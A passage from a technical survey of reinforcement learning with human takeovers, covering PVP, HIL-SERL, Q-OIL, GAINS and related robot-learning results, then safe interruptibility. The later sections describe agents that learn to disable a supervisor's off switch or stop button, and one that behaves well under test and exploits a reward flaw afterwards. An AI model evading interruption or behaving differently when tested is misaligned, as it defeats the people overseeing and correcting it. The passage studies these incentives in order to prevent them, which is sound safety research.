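Peng and colleagues tested PVP in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, with a bird's-eye image as input and a person supervising with a steering wheel. The agents learned to drive within about 30 minutes. Each method that used takeovers trained for 24,000 steps, while the standard reinforcement learning agents had a million steps and a hand-written reward:

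| Method | Steps controlled by a person | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 5,700 | 69% | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 64% | 47% |
| HACO | 4,800 | 52% | 40% |
| Imitation of recorded driving | 5,000 | 42% | 20% |
| PPO | 0 | 24% | 0% |
| TD3 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

Intervention weighted regression is an imitation method that gives extra weight to the steps a person controlled. In these tests the agents drove without help, but in the same town where they had trained, and the figures are for the best saved version of each agent. The figures measure success and progress, so they don't show how many crashes happened during training. Peng and colleagues counted those crashes on MetaDrive, and a later section compares the counts.

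They then changed parts of PVP to see which ones matter:

| Version of PVP | Steps controlled by a person | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 92% | 73% |
| Hand-written reward added | 4,400 | 79% | 47% |
| No balanced buffers | 2,800 | 62% | 33% |
| Agent's own steps discarded | 4,200 | 71% | 33% |
| Conservative Q-learning loss instead of labels | 8,000 | 62% | 27% |
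| Random policy | 12,300 | 40% | 20% |

Balanced buffers store the person's steps and the agent's steps separately, and each training batch is drawn half from one and half from the other. In a single buffer, the agent's steps would soon outnumber the person's, because takeovers become rarer as the agent improves. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a run, which takes only a moment, so there are few recordings of it. Agents without balanced buffers sometimes failed to learn this manoeuvre even after several demonstrations.

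The random version is built on SAC instead of TD3. Its car weaved, and people found it hard to respond when it suddenly veered toward the side of the road. They controlled almost twice as many steps as with the full method, which always takes the action it rates highest. Removing the randomness from HACO lowered its success rate from 40% to 20%, even though any method that relies on a supervisor should benefit from behaviour the supervisor can predict.

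The poor result with the hand-written reward is more surprising, because the reward gives the agent extra information. Peng and colleagues suggest that this reward may not match what people want.

Each modified version appears to have been run only once, so the differences between them are not reliable. Such figures can vary widely. HACO reached 83% on MetaDrive in its original paper, but only 36% when Peng and colleagues ran it there with a steering wheel. The evidence for the third term in the loss is clearer, since removing it lowered PVP's success rate on MetaDrive from 86% to 22%.

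PVP also works with DQN. In a small grid world where an agent has to find and open a door, plain DQN failed to learn the task, but DQN with PVP solved it.

### The supervisor's experience

Five students with driving licences rated four of the methods from 1 to 5 after training agents with them in random order:

| Question | HG-DAgger | Intervention weighted regression | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
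| Does the agent do what you intend? | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Does it learn fast and perform well? | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| How relaxed were you? | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

PVP ranked first on every question, but with only five people, its lead over intervention weighted regression on the last question is far too small to be meaningful. HACO was the most stressful, which fits its jerkier driving. How relaxed the supervisor feels also matters for safety, because a tired person is more likely to miss a dangerous action.

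Peng and colleagues proved a limit on harm during training that makes this explicit. Let κ be the rate at which bad actions get past the person, ε the rate at which the person's own actions are bad, and ψ the share of steps that the person controls. The expected discounted number of bad actions is then at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose a person misses a bad action once in a thousand steps, makes a bad move on 1% of the steps they control, and controls 30% of all steps. The rate of bad actions is at most 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.004, or 96 in 24,000 steps. If the agent improves until the person hardly ever takes over, the limit falls to about 24, because the person can still miss bad actions. The limit applies to any learning algorithm because it depends only on the person. It does not cover the finished agent, which drives without a person.

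Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, criticise PVP and similar methods for making the supervisor watch constantly and guess where the agent is heading. Their system displays the agent's predicted path, so the supervisor can step in before danger arises. It also applies each correction to several predicted states, teaching the agent to prefer the supervisor's action in all of them. This method trains the policy directly, without a Q-function, and learned faster than PVP in three test environments.

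Spreading a correction forward is risky because the right action may change along the way. If the engineer takes over at A to turn onto the long route, and the system predicts that the robot would otherwise have reached B, it will also recommend that turn at B, where the turn doesn't exist. Cai and colleagues therefore have to apply each correction far enough ahead to cover the dangerous states, but not so far that the labels become wrong.

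### From simulators to real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. They kept the +1 and −1 labels, the reward-free update and the balanced buffers, and added a term that makes the actor imitate the person's actions directly. Training from scratch took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervised driving, and less than 15 minutes including overheads.

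One task was to drive down a corridor using camera and depth images. The researchers compared the result with a robot trained to imitate about 2,000 steps of human driving, and ran 20 trials of each test:

| Test | Imitation | PVP with imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| Drive down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop when someone steps out | 60% | 100% |

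The imitating robot tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. A person had corrected the other robot in such positions, so it had practised recovering from them. It still failed three of the 20 trials with fixed obstacles and two of the 20 with a walking person. A failure could mean colliding or getting stuck, and the success rates don't separate the two.

In the second task, the robots had to follow a person at a distance of about 4 metres. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated. The imitating robot always failed on those turns. The delivery robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person moved.

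*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that trains a real ground vehicle with a critic that predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single value. The system fits this range around +1 for the person's action and around −1 for the action the person overrode.

All these uses of PVP rely on the person acting well. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that poor human actions damage learning, and the real-robot version assumes that human actions are optimal. Poor actions do damage because PVP gives a label of +1 to whatever the person does during a takeover. If the engineer panics at B and pulls the joystick back instead of driving forward, the robot learns that reversing on a ledge is the best thing to do.

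## Correcting real robots, and what happens when the corrections are poor

People who correct a real robot arm with a 3D mouse make many mistakes. Most recent work on this problem builds on HIL-SERL, a system that stores human corrections as ordinary experience and learns their value from the task reward.

### Corrections as ordinary experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that learn from camera images. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations, along with about 1,200 examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on those examples supplies the reward, positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The robot then practises while the operator watches, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover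 from.

The learner is RLPD, the version of SAC that RLIF also used. It draws half of each training batch from a buffer of demonstrations and half from a buffer of live experience. Steps controlled by the operator go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the live buffer. Human steps therefore make up at least half of each batch, however long the robot practises. A separate DQN opens and closes the gripper.

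The trained robots succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task. Inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard with two arms and flipping an object in a pan each took between one and two hours of training. Fitting a timing belt took six. Imitation learners averaged about 50% on the same tasks. (A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.)

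Live corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. When the robot trained without them, but with 200 demonstrations instead of about 20, its success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% on the flipping task, where corrections are hard to give. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three.

HIL-SERL robots also worked faster than the imitation learners, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which also gives the ledge a higher value than the long route for the delivery robot. If the engineer takes over at A and turns the robot onto the long route, HIL-SERL stores that turn as an ordinary step. The turn is worth 8.1 and the ledge 9, and the critic's values don't reflect the engineer's objection, so the robot goes back to the ledge.

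Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the value estimates then become too high and training can become unstable. Suppose the engineer takes over at B on every run and finishes the delivery. Every recorded exit from B then leads to the goal, so the critic may value B at close to 10. If the robot would still step sideways half the time on its own, B is worth only 5 without the engineer's help. Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster with short, specific corrections and freedom to explore in between.

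### When people intervene, and how well

HIL-SERL makes few assumptions about the operator, but other methods make strong ones. RLIF's simulated experts, for example, took over in response to single bad actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against real people's behaviour. Eight people with experience of using robot controls each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

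To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference agent on each task and used its values to score the robot's actions and situations. People were reacting to a lack of progress rather than to single bad actions. The robot's actions just before takeovers scored almost the same as its other actions, but the value of its situation had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover.

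A simple model of this behaviour makes a takeover more likely when

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ

where V* is the reference value of a state, k is the number of steps to look back and δ is a threshold. The best fit was nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the fitted model responds to a clear loss of value and not to a mere pause. On data held back from the fitting, it caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted really happened, so most of what makes a person step in at a given moment remains unexplained.

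The model did better at predicting which algorithms suit real people. Four participants trained robots with six algorithms, and the algorithms ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated supervisor based on progress. With the simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, HG-DAgger, the imitation method, looked better than it did with real people. This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons that used that kind of simulated supervisor.

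The corrections themselves were poor. The researchers scored each action by

n(s,a) / n(s,a*)

where n(s,a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action a, and a* is the reference agent's action. A perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

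Some of the difference came from people following a different plan from the robot's. A robot may be about to grasp an object from the left when the person, who can't see its plan, steers it to the right. Either grasp would work, but switching from one to the other partway through may fail.

These findings should be applied to safety with care. The score counts only steps to the goal, so it penalizes caution. When the engineer turns the delivery robot onto the long route, three steps from the goal instead of two, that correction scores 1.5, and backing away from a hazard would score worse. Participants also had little reason to step in early, because a simulated arm can't hurt anyone. The protocol had them intervene when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have contributed to the main finding. Someone supervising a car would presumably react to danger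 too.

### Keeping the bonus away from the mistake

If corrections are useful but unreliable, the agent should try them without having to follow them. Q-OIL does this by giving a small bonus, b, to every step that a person controls. With this bonus alone, the agent would learn to get into trouble, as happened with the simple reward for human control in the previous section.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward, with the update target

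r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the actor would choose next, and b is zero unless a person chose the action being updated. The actor follows the optimistic critic.

Suppose the floor is slippery one day and the robot slides off the ledge on one crossing in five. Moving forward from B is then worth 8 and the short route is worth 7.2, so turning onto the ledge is a mistake even by the delivery reward. Suppose also that the robot makes this mistake, the engineer takes over at B and drives it forward, and b is 2.

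1. With a single critic, Q(B, forward) becomes 8 + 2 = 10. The step before it has no bonus of its own, but its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. That is more than the long route's 8.1, so the robot learns to take the ledge.
2. With two critics, the optimistic value of moving forward at B is also 10, so the robot will try that action if it ever finds itself there. The step before it uses the task critic's value for B, which is still 8. Its target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the robot takes the long route.

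The bonus thus affects the choice at B but not the choice that led there. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single critic in a 20-by-20 grid, the bonus spread to every visited square and the agent got stuck, but with two critics it reached the goal. On simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. The separation isn't perfect, because raising a neural network's value for one step also tends to raise its values for similar steps.

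Q-OIL only withholds credit from the mistake, whereas RLIF penalises it. The difference matters on a dry floor, where the reward favours the ledge. If the engineer takes over at A and turns the robot onto the long route, the optimistic value of that turn is 8.1 plus a bonus of 2, or 10.1, and the robot follows that route. But when the robot later makes the same turn by itself, it gets no bonus, and the critic averages over turns with and without one. Once the engineer's turns make up less than 45% of those in the buffer, the average drops below 9 and the robot returns to the ledge.

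Teegavarapu and colleagues want the bonus to fade like this so that poor corrections leave no lasting bias. Their usual bonus was 0.025 for a task reward of 1, equivalent to 0.25 for the delivery robot. This is less than the 0.9 gap between the two routes, so the bonus could not change the robot's route even before it faded. The actor also imitates the person's actions slightly, which gives the person some further influence. Even so, Q-OIL is designed for an operator whose judgment is a worse guide than the reward, whereas an engineer worried about falls has reason to trust their own judgment over the reward.

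### Q-OIL on real robots

In the Q-OIL experiments, one person supervised a real robot arm as it learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods tested, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the same budget of at most 10,000 steps per task.

The two-arm tests started from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and trained a small network to adjust its movements. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, which is what Q-OIL becomes when the bonus is zero:

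| Task | Measure | No bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Full task completed | 0% | 50% |
| | Steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | Full task completed | 30% | 70% |
| | Steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 trials and is convincing within its limited scope. The coffee result comes from only ten trials per method, so the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Both methods improved on the pretrained model in the first half of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. The bonus seems to have helped mainly with the difficult second half.

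In simulation, Q-OIL's lead was largest when the supervisor giving corrections succeeded only about half the time. When the supervisor was an agent that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and imitation was competitive.

### Choosing by the worse outcomes

People are inconsistent about when to intervene as well as what to do. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames (a third of a second) between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

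This inconsistency adds noise to any method that learns from the timing of takeovers. GAINS, like RLIF, gives a penalty of −1 to the step just before a takeover, but it also gives +10 for completing the task. The same action in the same state may end in a penalty on one run and a success on the next. An ordinary critic learns only the average of these outcomes. GAINS instead trains two critics that each output 25 quantiles, numbers that describe the spread of possible returns from worst to best.

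During exploration, the actor proposes several actions. For each, GAINS averages the quantiles below a threshold, such as the worst half, then carries out the action with the highest average. Suppose no one takes over and the robot slides off the ledge on 8% of crossings. The short route then returns 9 on 92% of runs and 0 on the rest, an average of 8.28, which is higher than the 8.1 the long route always returns. Over the worst half of outcomes, however, the short route averages only 7.56, so GAINS takes the long route even though falls carry no penalty.

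This is only moderately cautious. An agent that judges by the average outcome accepts the ledge if it slips on less than 10% of crossings, and one that judges by the worst half of outcomes accepts it below 5%. Zhang and colleagues used the worst half on two of their simulated tasks and the worst 70% on the other two, where the limit would be 7%. A fall once in a hundred crossings would hardly affect the robot's choice. The actor also trains on average outcomes, so the pessimism affects only which of its proposals the robot carries out.

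Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe events when they tested GAINS in simulation. A run ended with a safety violation and a penalty of −1 if the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. On the hardest of the four tasks, arranging boxes, the trained agent succeeded 94% of the time without any violations, a success rate 44 percentage points above RLIF's and 67 above HIL-SERL's. When they removed the pessimistic choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and there were 28 more violations over training, on average.

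Another of their comparisons shows why a violation count isn't enough to judge an agent. They weakened the critic's response to large errors, which slowed its learning from the +10 reward. The agent then committed fewer violations but also succeeded 30.7% less often, because it avoided risk without pursuing the task.

The comparison with other methods may favor GAINS somewhat. People chose when to intervene in the simulations, but trained agents supplied the corrective actions, and on the box and rope tasks GAINS had trained those agents. RLIF also received the task reward and safety penalties, which its original version lacks. In a separate test, the original version performed comparably for about 3,000 steps and then deteriorated, because it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers.

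On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate within 35 to 60 minutes. Zhang and colleagues didn't count violations in these tasks.

### Other ways to use imperfect corrections

Several other methods build on HIL-SERL and try to learn more from corrections without copying their faults. SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), adjusts how strongly it pushes the robot to imitate the operator in each state. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

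*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human experience to set a minimum value for human-like actions. A separate learner estimates the value of a human-like action in each state, and training raises the main critic's estimate for that action whenever it is lower. A "human action fence" marks out the actions close to those people have taken. The robot is free to choose the highest-valued action inside the fence, and every action outside it is valued below the human-like one. The operator can also mark states as unrecoverable, which lowers their values directly. On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes and finished with success rates between 91.7% and 100%.

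The researchers designed the fence to speed up learning, but it would also keep the delivery robot off the ledge. If the engineer has only taken the long route from A, the short route lies outside the fence and its value stays below 8.1, no matter how many deliveries the robot makes. But the fence treats safe and dangerous unfamiliar actions alike. On one assembly task, removing the fence raised the success rate from 95% to 100%.

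OHP-RL, by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treats a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot proposed. It pushes the actor toward the first and away from the second, with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. During training, the target for this strength is

σ(Q(s,a_h) − Q(s,a_π))

where a_h is the person's action, a_π is what the robot would do now, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5. Guidance thus weakens once the robot has found something better. When the engineer corrects the robot at A, the difference is 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 and the strength is 0.29. The guidance is therefore weakest where the engineer and the reward disagree, which is where an engineer trying to prevent falls needs it most.

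Mo and colleagues also tested corrections in which the operator steered the robot away from unsafe regions without helping it toward the goal. With these corrections, OHP-RL's success rate on a sandbag-moving task fell from 68% to 52%, while SiLRI's fell from 66% to 30%. A supervisor concerned only with preventing accidents would often give corrections like these, and a method that imitates them learns little about the task.

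At each training step, *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compares the action the robot would take with the one stored in the buffer. The actor imitates whichever has the higher Q-value. The critic learns from the total reward that followed each recorded action, without using its own estimate of the next state's value. On a real USB insertion task, one version of the method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

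This critic has the fault that Q-OIL was designed to avoid. If the robot turns onto the ledge and the engineer rescues it at B, the recorded run ends in a delivery, so the turn gets full credit for a success that the engineer produced. The evidence is also thin, because Wang and Wang had not yet run the tests that would separate the effects of their two main changes. The six success rates in their real-robot table are identical to those in one of their simulated tasks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

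UniIntervene++ addresses poor corrections differently, by having two automatic helpers make most corrections instead of a person. A scheduler divides control between these helpers and the robot's own policy. It receives a small penalty whenever it calls a helper, and it regularly makes the robot work without help to measure how much the robot has learned. As the robot's success on a ring-moving task rose from zero to 88%, its own policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91%. When Lin and colleagues instead chose between the controllers with fixed probabilities, success on that task fell to 75%.

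### Success, effort and harm

HIL-SERL is the common reference point for these methods, but its results vary enormously from one set of real-robot tests to another:

| Tests | HIL-SERL's success rate | Success rate of the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's own | 100% | – |
| Max-Q selective imitation | 100% | 99% |
| UniIntervene++ | 75–90% | 85–97% |
| OHP-RL | 16–98% | 68–100% |
| ReF-HIL | 0–17% | 92–100% |

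The tasks and training times differ. HIL-SERL trained for up to six hours in its own tests, while ReF-HIL reached 90% success on every task in about an hour or less. The newer methods probably learn faster, but a low score for HIL-SERL after a short run doesn't show that it would have failed with more time.

The tests in the table, like Q-OIL's, measured success, speed and the amount of human control, but not harm. GAINS is the only one of these systems with a reported count of unsafe events, and that count comes from simulation. Mo and colleagues present OHP-RL partly as a way to explore more safely. They show a robot learning to press a bell from above instead of knocking it from the side, but they report only success rates, times and takeovers.

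The amount of human control is a poor substitute for a count of accidents. If people mostly step in when progress stalls, as they did in the Q-OIL study, then a falling share of human control mainly shows that the robot gets stuck less often. The share would also fall if the supervisor became tired or too trusting.

Much of the protection on the real robots came from fixed limits that were separate from learning from corrections. HIL-SERL's low-level controller restricts how hard the arm can push, so that random exploration doesn't break anything, and Q-OIL's single-arm setup keeps every movement inside a box. Luo and colleagues report that a computer started up after their robot had assembled parts of it, and that training had not damaged the components. That is encouraging, but without a comparison we can't tell how much the operator, the learned values and the controller each contributed.

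## How being overridden changes what the agent learns

When a person or program overrides an agent, the agent's experience changes, even if nobody intends it as a lesson. An agent that loses reward whenever a supervisor stops it could learn to avoid the supervisor or disable the stop button. It could also come to rely on the supervisor, or learn nothing from the overrides. The outcome depends largely on which action the update target uses.

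Suppose a supervisor watches the delivery robot and, on half of its visits to B, presses a button that ends the run with no reward. On the other visits, the robot moves forward and receives 10. The robot's data lists "stop" as a separate action, so Q(B, stop) is 0 and Q(B, forward) is 10. Q-learning uses the higher of the two and still values the short route at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually took at B, which averages 5, so it values the short route at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and takes the long one, worth 8.1. The Q-learning robot keeps driving onto the ledge, although it completes only half of its deliveries.

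### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to build an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider carrying boxes in more important.

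They model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The agent takes action a in state s with probability

θI(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy that replaces it during an interruption, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. I(s) is how often the interruption rule applies in state s, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys it. At B, I is 0.5 and θ is 1.

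An agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise to 1 in such a way that the agent's own policy π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. Such an agent eventually chooses its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning has this property under conditions similar to those of Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, its exploration must gradually fall to zero, and it must still carry out every action in every state infinitely often. Frequent interruptions can violate the last condition. If the supervisor stopped the robot on every visit to B, the robot would never move forward, and Q(B, forward) would keep its starting value. If that value were 0, the robot would never learn that the ledge leads to the goal, and if it were 12, the robot would keep heading for the ledge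 forever.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disobey some interruptions, but less and less often. In one of their schedules, an agent that has visited a state n times explores there with probability c/√n and disobeys an interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are at most 1. It does both with probability cc′/n, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, it still carries out every action infinitely often.

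With c′ = 1 and a press on every visit, the robot would disobey about 62 of the first 1,000 presses. With c′ = 0.1, it would disobey about six, but it would also learn more slowly. A stop button that sometimes does nothing, mostly early in training, is a real cost for a safety method. (The supervisor in the ledge example lets half of the visits pass, so there the button can work every time, provided the robot's state doesn't show whether someone has pressed it.)

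Sarsa is not safely interruptible because it learns the value of its interrupted behaviour. Drawing the next action in the update target from the agent's own policy fixes this, even when an interruption made the agent take a different action. At B the robot would choose to move forward, so this version values the short route at 9, as Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offered this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

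### Why the override drops out of the equation

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the result to almost any kind of override. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function, P_A(a|π,s), to the usual description of a task. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act. The model also covers accidental changes to actions, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

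The proof for Q-learning is short. Once learning has converged, the Q-values satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. The reward and the next state depend only on the state and the action carried out, and the maximum covers all actions. P_A does not appear anywhere, so the equation and its solution are the same as for the task without overrides. Overrides affect how often the agent gets data on each action, but this makes no difference in the limit if it carries out every action infinitely often.

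Sarsa's target needs a next action, which the designer can take from two places. Virtual Sarsa, as Langlois and Everitt call it, takes the action from the agent's own policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, including any override. Both are on-policy, so the common explanation that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones don't is too simple. SAC and TD3 resemble Virtual Sarsa because their targets use the action the actor would choose next, but the proofs cover only tabular algorithms.

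Some algorithms have no Q-function and search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, taking full account of overrides. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) noted in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that Orseau and Armstrong had not spelled out how safe interruptibility affects an agent's incentives. Langlois and Everitt distinguish an agent's incentive to change its surroundings, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch, from its incentive to change its policy so that it doesn't trigger an override. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither incentive, Empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and direct reward maximisation creates both.

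They tested this on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

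| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (direct reward maximisation) | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw afterwards, which Langlois and Everitt call a kind of "treacherous turn". Q-learning earned the least, but they considered it arguably preferable because its attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor.

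### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the same question. An agent walks through a corridor to a goal, and at one cell it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy agent closely related to A3C, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of DQN, did not.

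In a slightly modified version, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed it. (Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training, probably because of a fixed learning rate.)

A second test by Leike and colleagues shows a case where an agent does worse by ignoring changes to its actions. The agent can collect a flask of whisky worth 5 on its way to a goal worth 50, but 90% of its actions are random after it drinks. Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-values were calculated as if it could still walk straight to the goal. It learned to avoid the flask when it used Sarsa's update rule instead. In Langlois and Everitt's version, every algorithm that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and every algorithm that disabled the switch avoided the whisky.

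### Which action goes into the data

Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed their code to update the value of the action the agent had actually carried out. If the delivery robot's data records the actions it proposed, every visit to B counts as "forward", including those that the supervisor ends. Q(B, forward) then averages 5, the short route is worth 4.5, and the Q-learning robot avoids the ledge as Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can use this deliberately. Recording the proposed actions after the agent drinks the whisky would make Q-learning treat the randomness as part of the environment, so it would learn to avoid the flask.

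*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists four options for recording a step in which a safety system changed the agent's action: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the action carried out, or both the penalised proposal and the action carried out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the action carried out. This keeps the values accurate, as in the earlier example of a shield that moves the robot forward at B, but the critic's training data then doesn't show which actions were overridden.

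Multi-step targets can make a Q-learner sensitive to overrides. A two-step target for the turn onto the ledge includes the reward for whatever happens at B, so it is 9 when the supervisor lets the robot pass and 0 when the supervisor stops it, which averages to 4.5. Leike and colleagues used one-step targets because Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step targets. Many deep Q-learners, including DQfD, use multi-step targets, so one can't assume that an agent ignores overrides just because it uses Q-learning.

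### What an agent misses by ignoring overrides

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and ask how to keep interruptions from distorting it. But the delivery robot's reward leaves out falls, so the supervisor's stops may be its only evidence that the ledge is dangerous. Suppose the floor at B is slippery and the robot slides off on 8% of the crossings it attempts. Without interruptions, the short route is then worth 8.28, still more than the long route's 8.1, so the Q-learning robot takes the ledge. The robot falls on 4% of its runs while the supervisor stops half of the crossings, and on 8% after the supervisor leaves.

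Sarsa trained on executed actions takes the long route while the supervisor is present, and it stays on that route if training ends when the supervisor leaves. If training continues, occasional trips across the ledge raise the value of the short route toward 8.28 as exploration fades, and the robot eventually goes back to that route.

The same sensitivity can lead Sarsa to evade the supervisor. Suppose the floor is dry, the long route is closed, and a switch one step off the short route disables the supervisor's button. Using the switch first makes the trip three steps long, so it is worth 8.1. Sarsa uses the switch because it values the direct trip at only 4.5, whereas Q-learning values the direct trip at 9 and therefore doesn't use the switch.

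Ignoring overrides doesn't protect the switch, though. If the switch lay on the direct path, the Q-learning robot would drive over it on every run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for controls that let operators pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop.

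### Penalties bring the dependence back

RLIF and HACO deliberately make the agent learn from takeovers by penalising it for them. The penalty is either part of the reward or a separate signal that the agent minimises, so the proof no longer rules out evasion. Suppose the engineer subtracts 2 from the reward for turning onto the ledge whenever the supervisor then stops the robot. On a dry floor, Q-learning now values the short route at 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, so the robot takes the long one, as the engineer hoped. But if the long route is closed, the trip past the switch is worth 8.1, which is more than the short route, so the robot now disables the button.

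Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give a general form for such penalties. If the agent proposes action u and a safety filter changes it to u_safe, the reward becomes

R − α‖u − u_safe‖²

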